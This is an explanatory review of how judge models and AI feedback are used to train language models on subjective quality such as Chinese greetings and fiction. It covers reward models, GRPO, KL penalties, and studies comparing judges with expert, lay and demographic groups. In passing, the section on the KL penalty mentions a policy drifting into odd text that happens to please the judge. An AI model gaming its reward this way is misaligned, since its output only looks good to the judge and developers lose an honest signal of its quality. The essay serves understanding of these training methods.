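# Whose judgement sets the target when AI feedback trains models on subjective quality

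## How a model's opinion of quality becomes a training signal

Developers train language models using programs that check whether a model has solved an equation or written code that passes its tests. No such check exists for whether a story moves its readers or a research idea deserves the effort. These are questions of subjective quality, meaning that competent people disagree about them and no answer key or test settles the disagreement.

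Developers who want to train a model for subjective quality often have a second model, called a judge model, score or compare its outputs. The training signal this produces is called AI feedback. The model being trained is the policy, and the reward is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. People supply all of the judge model's standards, through the text and ratings it learned from, the criteria in its instructions and the examples it is shown, so AI feedback indirectly trains the policy towards some people's taste.

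*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) compares two forms of AI feedback on the modest task of writing Chinese greetings for festivals and for occasions such as buying a new car. The team, from Baidu and Beihang University, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with seven billion parameters.

The first reward came from a trained reward model, a network that reads a greeting and returns one number. The team collected 7,896 judgements of which of two greetings was better, trained the network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Four prompted models, rather than a person, made each judgement. One listed a greeting's merits, another listed its faults, a third weighed the two lists and a fourth reviewed the decision. The second reward came directly from a large model whose prompt held ten principles, and which answered 1 for an excellent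 greeting and 0 for anything less. The team developed that prompt by having one model write poor greetings that were hard to spot while another tried to catch them, and by using labelled examples to correct the second model's mistakes.

Human evaluators then marked the results against a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted. For common festival greetings, they rated 57.6% of the untrained model's output as good, and 95.0% after training with the principle-guided judge. Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge beats the reward model, but their figures support a narrower claim, that the judge worked without prior fine-tuning on examples and took fewer resources to set up. Training with the reward model alone never converged, so its only usable result started from a policy already fine-tuned on examples. When both methods started from that policy, the evaluators slightly preferred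 the reward model's greetings, 94.6% to 93.0% on common occasions and 91.2% to 90.2% on ordinary ones.

### From human raters to model raters

The reward model is the older device. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the technique that made ChatGPT possible, sets out the original recipe: train a model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the second. The fitting relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If texts A and B have scores a and b, then

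P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding ten to every score changes none of them, so a reward model of this kind has no fixed score at which a text becomes good.

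The formula also gives each text only one score, regardless of who reads it. If three in four raters prefer text A to text B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The gap is the same whether all the raters were unsure or a quarter of them had different taste and firmly preferred B.

In 2022 Anthropic replaced the human rater in part of this recipe with a model. Its method, Constitutional AI, starts from a list of principles that people wrote. As Lambert describes it, a model first criticises and revises its own answers using principles from the list, and the revised answers become training examples. Then a model reads pairs of answers, with principles for context, and picks the better one. These picks replace the human comparisons. Anthropic called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, and it has long been a default. Early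 AI judges picked an answer by giving its letter, A or B, the higher probability. Current ones usually write out their reasons first, and since late 2024 developers have increasingly given them a separate rubric for each prompt.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI labels is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The rule works well enough when there is a right answer. When quality is subjective, some of the "noise" in human labels is real disagreement between people. A judge model that returns the same verdict every time removes that disagreement without resolving it.

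### One training step

The greetings study used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several drafts in reply to the same request, each draft receives a reward, and the algorithm updates the policy based on how each reward compares with the others in its group.

When the rewards come from pairwise comparisons, the simplest version has the judge compare every draft with every other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, define a draft's score as its win rate, the number of drafts it beats divided by the number it meets. They run each comparison twice with the order swapped, because judge models tend to favour a position. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage:

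advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For example, a model might write four drafts of a requested New Year greeting to a grandmother. Draft A recalls a particular family dinner, B uses the zodiac animal in an original image, C is graceful but general, and D strings together traditional four-character idioms. A judge that values originality and personal detail might rank them from A (best) to D (worst). The drafts' mean win rate against each other would then be 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.373.

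| Draft | Win rate | Advantage | Advantage under a judge with the opposite ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, family memory | 1 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| B, fresh image | 2/3 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| C, graceful, general | 1/3 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| D, set idioms | 0 | −1.34 | 1.34 |

The update makes drafts with positive advantages more probable and drafts with negative advantages less probable. For each draft, it divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the policy that wrote the draft, then multiplies the advantage by this ratio. It clips the ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

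The last column is plausible. Wei and colleagues describe Chinese greetings as formulaic, with many set phrases and auspicious idioms, and a judge that valued correct form most could well rank D first. Switching to that judge reverses every sign, so the same four drafts push the policy in the opposite direction. Smaller disagreements between judges do less harm, and how much depends on which drafts they affect. A judge that swaps only B and C changes the two small numbers but not the two large ones.

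Severity, on the other hand, has no effect here, because a harsh judge and a lenient one that rank the drafts alike produce identical advantages. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which trained a model to write short stories, relied on this when it substituted a cheap grader for an expert one. The instructions for building the cheap grader's rubric specified that the two graders should agree on advantage rather than absolute reward.

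Standardising can also amplify noise in the judge's marks. Suppose the judge marks each draft separately instead of comparing them, and gives 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81. These standardise to the same four advantages as in the table. If the judge's marks vary by 0.02 from one reading to the next, the order is largely luck, but the policy still learns from it at full strength. Zhang and colleagues found something close to this in practice. As a policy improves, its drafts become more alike and their separate marks get closer together. In the example they measured, the judge's random variation was about as large as the spread between drafts.

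Exact ties in the marks cause the opposite problem, because every advantage is then zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a reward function that gives most of a group the same score contributes little to learning, however many of the drafts were wrong. The 1-or-0 judge in the greetings study has this problem. By the end it passed 96.6% of the policy's common festival greetings, and at that rate, if drafts pass independently, 87% of groups of four contain only passes.

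Comparisons avoid the bunching of scores, but they don't help when a judge cannot tell two drafts apart, because it can still pick a winner at random. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two graders on the same labelled preferences, one that returns a number and one that writes out a comparison. The comparison grader was much better at ranking answers, but most of its lead disappeared when the researchers used its confidence in a verdict as the reward. The trained policy improved when they instead rewarded each answer by its number of wins.

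In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar contest on long research reports. After one pass through the training data, the policy trained on win rates scored 46.25 on their benchmark, against 38.60 for one trained on a single overall mark and 42.79 for one trained on marks for each rubric item. After a second pass, the win-rate policy reached 50.57, but GDPO, another method that kept separate rubric marks, reached 50.71. As in much of this literature, the same model, here Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was the judge in both training and evaluation. The scores therefore show that the policy learned to satisfy that judge, and are weaker evidence that readers would find the reports better.

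Comparing every pair of drafts takes six comparisons for four drafts and 28 for eight, before any swapping of order. Fewer are needed if the judge compares each draft with an anchor, which is a fixed output or scored example. Zhang and colleagues used the draft the policy writes when it always picks its most probable next word as the anchor. Anchors alone lost detail, because two drafts that both beat the anchor may never be compared with each other. When anchors were used only to seed a knockout tournament, eight drafts needed 14 comparisons, and the trained policy won 32.5% of its test comparisons, compared with 32.9% when training used every pair. *Writing-Zero* (2025), an earlier project on creative writing, uses a draft from the same group as a temporary reference.

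### The pull towards the starting point

Left to the reward alone, a policy can wander into strange text that happens to please the judge. GRPO therefore subtracts a penalty from what it maximises:

objective = advantage-weighted gain − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, we sample text from the current policy, divide the probability the policy gives that text by the probability the starting model gives it, and average the logarithm of this ratio. The result is zero before training and grows as the policy diverges from the starting model. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes that divergence.

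Developers weight the divergence penalty very differently. Wei and colleagues used a β of 0.001, and their measured divergence settled at roughly 0.8 to 1.2. The penalty was therefore about 0.001, a weak constraint compared with advantages whose typical size is 1. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, drops the penalty. That seems reasonable when a rule checks each answer, because strange text earns nothing unless it is correct, but a judge scoring greetings could reward strange text.

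The penalty doesn't measure quality, but it favours the starting model's habits of phrasing and subject, which come from the text and ratings used to train it. The larger β is, the less the judge's preferences can change those habits.

### Where people's judgement comes in

Human judgement enters this loop at five points, and different people may stand at each of them.

- The judge's own training. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built a judge of stories at Alibaba from more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had labelled, then added pairs labelled by other models. It matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of test pairs, so on nearly a third of such pairs its verdict points away from theirs. The team acknowledges that it reflects the particular annotators who took part.
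- The criteria. The rubric in the greetings study gives language and creativity 30% each, emotional resonance and cultural appropriateness 15% each, and richness of content 10%, with marks from 1 to 3 and a pass at 2. A correct but conventional greeting with marks of 3, 1, 2, 3 and 2 in that order averages 2.15 and passes. Move 20 points of weight from language to creativity and it averages 1.75 and fails.
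- The anchors and examples. Before the prompted models in the greetings study debated a draft, a search step fetched similar greetings from a store of 23,442 to serve as benchmarks of quality. Somebody has to decide what belongs in such a store, and fixed anchors can also shift the scale on which a judge marks everything else.
- The labels. Wei and colleagues filled that store with greetings that users had often clicked and copied, and they used the same signs of popularity to label the 2,000 greetings on which they tested their judges. "Good" there meant popular with the users of an online service, much as it means well cited for judges that learn from citation counts.
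- The rule for combining disagreement. Li and colleagues kept a model-labelled pair only if every model chose the same story in both orders, which removes the contested cases from that part of the training data. Wang and colleagues put each comparison to their judge several times and took the majority verdict. Where the verdicts ran in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, they applied the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. They needed a voting rule to reconcile one judge with itself; with several judges, or several publics, the choice of rule also decides whose verdicts give way.

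## Judge models compared with expert and ordinary readers

A judge model can train a policy to write well only if the judge's verdicts depend on how good the writing is. This is hard to check because the texts being compared usually differ in other ways too. If one text contains a mistake or ignores part of the request, a judge that detects only such faults can appear to judge writing well.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance and the open-source research community M-A-P, tries to remove these differences. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres that include fiction, poetry, scripts and advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the team discarded any with serious errors of grammar or fact. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable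 and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not wildly different.

Fourteen language models then chose the better text in each pair, with instructions to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. They averaged 53.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Four standard reward models, which return a single number, averaged 52.7%. Such models reach 95% on RewardBench, an older test of spotting unsafe answers, factual errors and ignored instructions.

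Many of the judges were not guessing, even though these averages are close to what guessing would produce. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model, chose the annotators' favourite in 68.7% of the English pairs, while OpenAI's o3 did so in only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs. On 600 pairs, guessing would rarely give a score more than four points from 50%, so o3 tended to prefer the text that the annotators liked less. Most judges did the same with English scripts, where thirteen of the fourteen scored below 50% and three scored 17.4%. The percentages imply only about 23 pairs of scripts, so the exact figures mean little, but the judges mostly erred in the same direction.

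Results also varied widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators on 80.0% of English poetry and 34.8% of English scripts. The reward models differed most on Chinese poetry, where they ranged from 18.2% to 81.8%, but this probably means that one model got two answers right out of eleven and another got nine. Results varied less in the larger genres, though still enough that a developer who checked a judge on one kind of writing could be misled by its results on another.

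The reward model RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, did much better than the other reward models, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The team concludes that judging subjective quality needs explicit reasoning. But two related models that also reason first scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and general-purpose models with extra reasoning did no better than those without, so something else about RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B must explain most of its lead.

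The benchmark also has weaknesses. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so they were only loosely matched for length. Two of the four standard reward models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error and makes the 52.7% a little doubtful. The judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Most importantly, four annotators set the standard for all 1,200 English pairs, after discussing their disagreements in training. A low score shows that a judge differs from those four people, not necessarily that it can't recognise quality.

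*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that judge models' ratings correlate highly with people's when they are used to rank whole story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. Averaging over many stories cancels much of the error in ranking systems. Training doesn't benefit from this averaging because it compares a few drafts by the same policy, one request at a time.

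### Machine-written stories and a uniform taste

A judge model's preferences become much easier to predict when it has to rate stories by people against stories by models. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to each other's prompts, and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100. Without knowing where the stories came from, 115 people rated them from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, including originality, surprise, fluency and overall creativity. Llama-3.3-70B, which had written none of the stories, rated them on the same dimensions, also blind.

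The human readers rated the AI stories significantly higher than the other set on two of the eleven dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, and their ratings did not differ significantly on the other nine. The judge model scored the AI stories higher on all eleven and gave every AI story full marks on six, including originality and creativity.

Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, meaning a judge's tendency to rate its own text or similar models' text above human text. One way to measure it is the human–model gap, the average score for human work minus the average score for model work on the same task. Averaged over the eleven dimensions, the gap was −0.40 for the judge and −0.14 for the readers. The readers also favoured the AI stories, on every dimension except surprise, but only about a third as much on average. On overall creativity the two gaps were nearly equal, at −0.10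 for the judge and −0.11 for the readers, but only the judge's was statistically significant, because its scores barely varied.

Those bunched marks may harm training more than the gap does, since a policy learns nothing from tied drafts. The judge's marks did vary on the human stories, so Tutone and colleagues could compare its ranking of them with the readers'. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and found 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

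Some of that mismatch comes from the human ratings. Each story received about 2.2 ratings, so its average depended heavily on who read it. Readers could also choose an Italian version of each story, and Italian was the first language of 91% of them. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose the Italian version read a person's story in a model's prose, which could have made the two sets seem more alike than they were.

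When models wrote both stories, a judge model again chose consistently while readers were divided. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) paired stories by reasoning models with stories by models that don't reason first. Its judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. Seven human readers preferred the reasoning models' stories overall in 55.2% of their votes, with individual readers ranging from 36.7% to 80.0%. When both models came from DeepSeek, the readers leaned towards the one without reasoning, but the judge chose the reasoning model's story in 19 of 20 pairs.

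Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55.2% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 between two scores, and a preference of 59 in 60 corresponds to a gap of about 4. A reward model fitted to the judge's choices would therefore learn a much stronger preference than the readers had, and would miss that they disagreed.

Judge models may favour some stories partly because their prose is predictable. Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, which is higher when a language model is worse at predicting the next word. The judge model gave less predictable stories lower scores on every dimension, even novelty and originality, where one might expect higher scores. Readers also rated less predictable stories lower, but the relationship was weak.

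Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes a model's own writing more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether it also makes models prefer predictable writing when they judge, by having models at successive stages of training choose between stories from a different model family. Their preference for predictable writing barely increased. A developer therefore can't infer what a model will reward from how it writes.

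### Where trained and untrained readers part

Tutone and colleagues averaged the ratings of professors, students and people from outside universities. Averaging can hide disagreement between expert readers, who have professional training in the form they are judging, and lay readers, who don't.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, gave expert and ordinary readers the same texts. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, and asked them to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of 30 living authors and had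 it repeat the task.

For each pair of human and AI excerpts, three of the MFA writers and five lay readers chose the better one without knowing its origin. No writer judged their own work. The majority in each group decided the result, and the groups chose the AI excerpt this often:

| Question and type of AI text | Experts | Lay readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better writing, prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% |
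| Better writing, fine-tuned model | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 81.1% | 80.0% |

The experts preferred the human writing to that of prompted models 82.7% of the time. Lay readers preferred the AI writing in 56.0% of 150 pairs, which is within the range of chance. The paper's results section describes no clear preference among them, although its abstract says they consistently preferred AI writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

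The two groups gave different reasons. Lay readers praised excerpts that flowed well, were organised or were easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or beautiful without explaining why. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although long sentences are a hallmark of his style. The experts wrote more, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what an image contributed to the theme and whether the excerpt justified its tone, and they marked down overwriting and needless explanation.

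This helps explain the reversal after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that training on an author's books removed the clichés and ornamental phrasing by which experts had recognised AI text. If so, the experts had been objecting to features of the prose that a model can learn to avoid. However, the finding does not cover fiction in general. The human competitors were writing short imitations to a specification, and the researchers excluded the famous authors' own passages because readers might have recognised them. The experts were also young writers living in the United States, mostly from similar programmes, and some of their agreement may reflect what those programmes teach.

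Differences between readers also help explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. In 2024 Porter and Machery reported that ordinary readers preferred AI poems to poems by canonical authors, including Shakespeare. Davis replied the same year in a paper whose title calls ChatGPT's poetry incompetent and banal. In other studies of that period, literary experts compared professional writers with models and clearly preferred the writers.

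Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five datasets from this dispute, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and changes in sentiment. For each reader, they trained a small classifier to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, then recorded which features it relied on. An algorithm then sorted the readers into two groups using only the features their classifiers relied on, with no information about who was an expert.

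The groups nevertheless largely matched readers' expertise. Most lay readers were in the first group, which Marco and colleagues call "surface-focused". Their preferences depended on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, and they liked prose that was elaborate but still easy to read. Most critics and professional writers were in the second, "holistic" group, whose preferences depended more on thematic variety, rhythm, rhetoric and how feeling changes through a story. Literature students were divided between the two.

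Readers favoured the AI text 57.6% of the time in a dataset rated by business students, 23.0% in one rated by literature students, and 13.1% and 2.2% in two rated by critics and writers. The difference in readers doesn't explain the whole fall, because the texts differed too. The business students compared a small model with average writers, while the 2.2% comes from a comparison of early chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. The classifiers are better evidence because they are based on preferences within each dataset, and the experiment by Chakrabarty and Dhillon is better still because both groups read the same pairs.

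Ordinary readers sometimes like AI text even when they notice a quality that a critic would object to. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found the AI story more enjoyable than the human one in 67% of preference ratings. Calling something kitsch is usually a criticism, but these readers defined the word differently. Among those whose definition concerned fluency, 80.0% enjoyed the AI story more when they thought it was the kitschier of the two, compared with 52.0% when they thought the human story was. Among those who understood kitsch as bad art, only 28.6% enjoyed the AI story more when they thought it was kitschier, compared with 90.7% when they thought the human story was.

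### Which readers judges resemble

If expert and lay readers prefer different things, a judge model that agrees with "people" must agree with some of them more than others. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested one judge against the preferences of both groups. In the study, 26 professional writers read passages closely and marked phrases that were novel and phrases that didn't work in context. GPT-5 was given some of these annotations as examples and did the same for a new set of passages. The researchers then checked whether GPT-5's counts of these phrases, adjusted for passage length, predicted which of two passages readers had preferred.

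The expert preferences came from comparisons between human and AI imitations of famous authors, much like those of Chakrabarty and Dhillon. The crowd preferences came from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more novelty (odds ratio 1.88, where 1 means no relationship). The crowd leaned the same way, but the relationship was weaker (odds ratio 1.24) and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

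The result was different for phrases that didn't fit their context. The more of these GPT-5 flagged in a passage, the less likely the crowd was to prefer it (odds ratio 0.77), while expert preferences showed no relationship. One interpretation is that GPT-5 flags the phrases the crowd finds jarring, whereas writers are more willing to accept an odd phrase that has a purpose.

That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. GPT-5 was poor at finding the phrases that the professional writers thought out of place. It scored about 13.5 out of 100 for overlap with the writers' marks, where random selection would have scored 2.3. For novel phrases it scored 41.3, where random selection would have scored 9.6. The expert estimate is also so imprecise that its margin of error includes the value found for the crowd. Saakyan and colleagues show that a developer couldn't have used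 these context scores to predict expert taste, but they don't establish that the two groups care about context differently.

In the study of eleven dimensions, readers' marks for a story's overall creativity correlated most closely with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity marks correlated most closely with elaboration and were unrelated to surprise. This makes the judge look rather like the surface-focused readers of Marco and colleagues. But most readers in the eleven-dimension study weren't literary professionals either, and they did value surprise. So the judge shared something with lay readers but wasn't a good substitute for them.

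Judge models can agree with experts about summaries more closely than ordinary readers do. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judge models with experts and paid crowd workers on coherence, consistency, relevance and fluency. On the first three, both models agreed with the experts much more than the crowd's median rating did. The crowd workers' most common rating was 4 on every criterion, so they barely distinguished between the criteria. On fluency, the models and the crowd both agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

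Even there, the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, contained information that the scores left out. The researchers trained simple predictors on these activations and recovered the experts' fluency ratings moderately well, with agreement of 0.42 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Judges may therefore differ from experts partly because of how they convert that information into a score.

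Summaries are probably easier for a judge model to assess than stories, because it can check each one against a source text. None of these studies had experts, lay readers and a judge model compare the same pairs of stories. The resemblance between judge models and lay readers is therefore inferred from separate experiments, and it could easily change with the model, the prompt or the genre.

### How far experts agree with one another

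A developer could train a judge model on expert verdicts alone, but how well that can work depends on how much the experts agree. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, experts' agreement on writing quality ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 on kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lay readers' agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.22.

A simple model turns these figures into a ceiling for a judge. Suppose each pair contains one text that the group as a whole favours, and each reader picks it with probability p, independently of the others. If the two possible answers are equally common, then

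kappa = (2p − 1)², and so p = (1 + √kappa) / 2

For the experts, p is between 0.82 and 0.91, so a judge that always picked the group's favourite would match a single expert 82% to 91% of the time and the majority of three experts 91% to 98% of the time. It would match a single lay reader only 63% to 73% of the time.

The judges described so far fall well short of the expert ceiling. They averaged 53.9% on WritingPreferenceBench, which had dropped the pairs its annotators disputed most. Even the judge that Li and colleagues trained on screenwriters' labels matched only 68.3% of the screenwriters' choices. Those experts may have agreed with each other less than the MFA writers did, but their agreement would have to be far lower to explain the whole shortfall.

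The model also assumes that every departure from the group's favourite is a mistake. If experts have different tastes, there may be no shared favourite for a judge to learn. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats disagreement as a structural property of creative evaluation. It cites, among other evidence, the wide variation in researchers' ratings of the novelty of AI-generated research ideas.

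How much experts agree depends on what they are asked to judge. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers of Korean essays agreed fairly well about organisation, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 means identical marks. They agreed little on creativity or on whether the phrasing sounded natural. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts judging very short Spanish stories agreed most about two written by an expert author.

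The professional writers who marked individual phrases for Saakyan and colleagues seem to agree more, with kappas of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit in context. But only 589 of the 2,783 phrases they considered seemed novel to any of them. Much of their agreement was about which phrases were unremarkable, which is of limited help to a judge looking for good ones.

Older research contains examples of both strong agreement and strong disagreement about writing. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile in which raters agreed extremely closely about the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. It also describes a 1975 experiment in which a writer named Ross retyped Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, which had won the National Book Award, and submitted it under a pseudonym. The publisher Houghton Mifflin praised its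 style but rejected it.

A likely reason for such differences is the range of quality in the writing being judged. Teenagers' writing runs from weak to very good, and most trained readers can tell the weakest from the best. A policy's drafts for a single request are much more alike, so a developer should expect experts to agree less about them than the 2004 study suggests.

Experts don't fully agree with themselves, either. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts (three from language research and six from the IT industry) who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. About three months later, the team asked them to rescore some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so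 the exact rate is uncertain.

Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores. Before any adjustment, it gave exactly the same score as one expert 33.8% of the time and as another only 2.3%. An off-the-shelf judge therefore already matches some experts better than others, whether or not its developer chose those experts. Fine-tuning on a few of an expert's scores often helped considerably, in one case raising the match from 9.4% to 45.9%. Model editing, which makes small targeted changes to a model's weights, worked best when the team supplied only the expert's professional background. Adding the expert's own stated criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine experts.

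The experts repeated so few of their own scores that exact matches are a harsh test. The size of the errors is more informative. The experts' second scores never differed from their first by more than one point, but the edited model was off by two or more points in 41.6% of cases.

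## Which social groups and cultures text and image scorers agree with

Readers differ in age, race, schooling and nationality as well as in literary training, and a scorer may agree with some groups more than others. To find out, researchers measure how closely the scorer's judgements match each group's on the same items. They then check whether the differences between groups persist across scorers and tasks, because a single scorer tested against a few raters will always seem closer to some groups.

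Averaging a group's ratings can hide how much its members disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups have a mean of 2.5, but the men nearly agreed and the women did not.

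The team therefore compares whole distributions, using the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a set of piles of earth on the points of the scale, the distance is the amount of earth we must move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it travels. On a scale with K points,

similarity = 1 − distance / (K − 1)

To turn the men's ratings into the women's, we move half of the ratings down one point and a quarter of them up two points. The distance is 1, so the similarity is 0.75. Llama 3.1 70B, with no information about the raters, put most of its probability on the third and fourth points. The similarity of its ratings was about 0.76 to the men's and 0.64 to the women's. This difference means little with only four raters in each group, so researchers average over thousands of texts.

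### Reward models and survey opinions

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied a similar measure to seven open-source reward models. The main test used OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys with the answers of 60 social groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with each group's answers. A second test used PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and details about those people.

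How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. Similarity to all PRISM respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings on OpinionQA. A Friedman test, which checks whether some groups rank higher across models more often than chance would allow, gave p < 0.001. The models agreed most with people from the American South with less formal education. Their rankings were most consistent for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), much less so for ethnicity (0.30), and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05).

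These tests measure social opinions on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships, not taste. A reward model could match a group's political opinions but not its preferences in fiction. Most of the data also dates from the third quarter of 2024, so the models tested are old.

Some of the consistency could also come from how scores are converted into distributions. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the conversion produces a nearly even distribution, which will be closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. Several such models would rank the groups similarly even though their scores don't reflect any group's views.

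### Telling a judge whom to represent

Occhipinti and colleagues guarded against this problem with a second measure, which depends only on whether a model's most probable answer is also the group's most common one. They tested 23 open-weight models on the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. Their data covered 7,210 texts and 971 annotators, with about six ratings per text. These tasks are closer to literary judgement than survey questions are, since annotators rated how a text comes across, but they didn't judge which text is better.

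When not told whom to represent, the models agreed most with White and college-educated annotators. All eleven base models, which had been trained only to predict text, were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. So were most of the twelve instruction-tuned models, which had also been trained to follow requests. The average difference in similarity between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one point. Differences in similarity between men and women were below 0.01.

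This conflicts with Elle's finding that reward models agreed best with less educated people. The models, tasks and measures all differed, so both results could be right in their own settings. A developer can't safely assume that the group a judge agrees with most on one task will be the same on another.

Telling models whom to represent, for instance by asking them to answer as a Black woman would, brought ten of the eleven base models closer to the groups named. Among the instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use as judges, it brought five closer, moved five further away and left two unchanged, so the average effect was close to zero.

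That average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. The instruction brought the tuned models closer to White, male, college-educated and high-school-educated annotators. It moved them away from Black, Asian and female annotators and from those with graduate degrees. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black annotators, by 0.035 for both Asian annotators and women, and by 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, similarity did not fall for any of the minority profiles.

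The ratings in the next table suggest why. For each group, the table shows how far the average offensiveness rating was from the average of all annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the matching instruction moved the tuned models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift in the models' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
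| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the models overstated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models predicted that women would find the comments more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the instruction triggers a stereotype of the group.

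Before the instruction, the models rated politeness 0.38 on average, while people rated it 0.58. Most profiles raised the models' ratings, which corrected this general error whether or not the named group gave unusually high ratings. The instruction to represent Asian annotators also raised the ratings, even though those annotators rated politeness lower than average. The better results on politeness therefore don't show that the models were any better at predicting how the groups differ.

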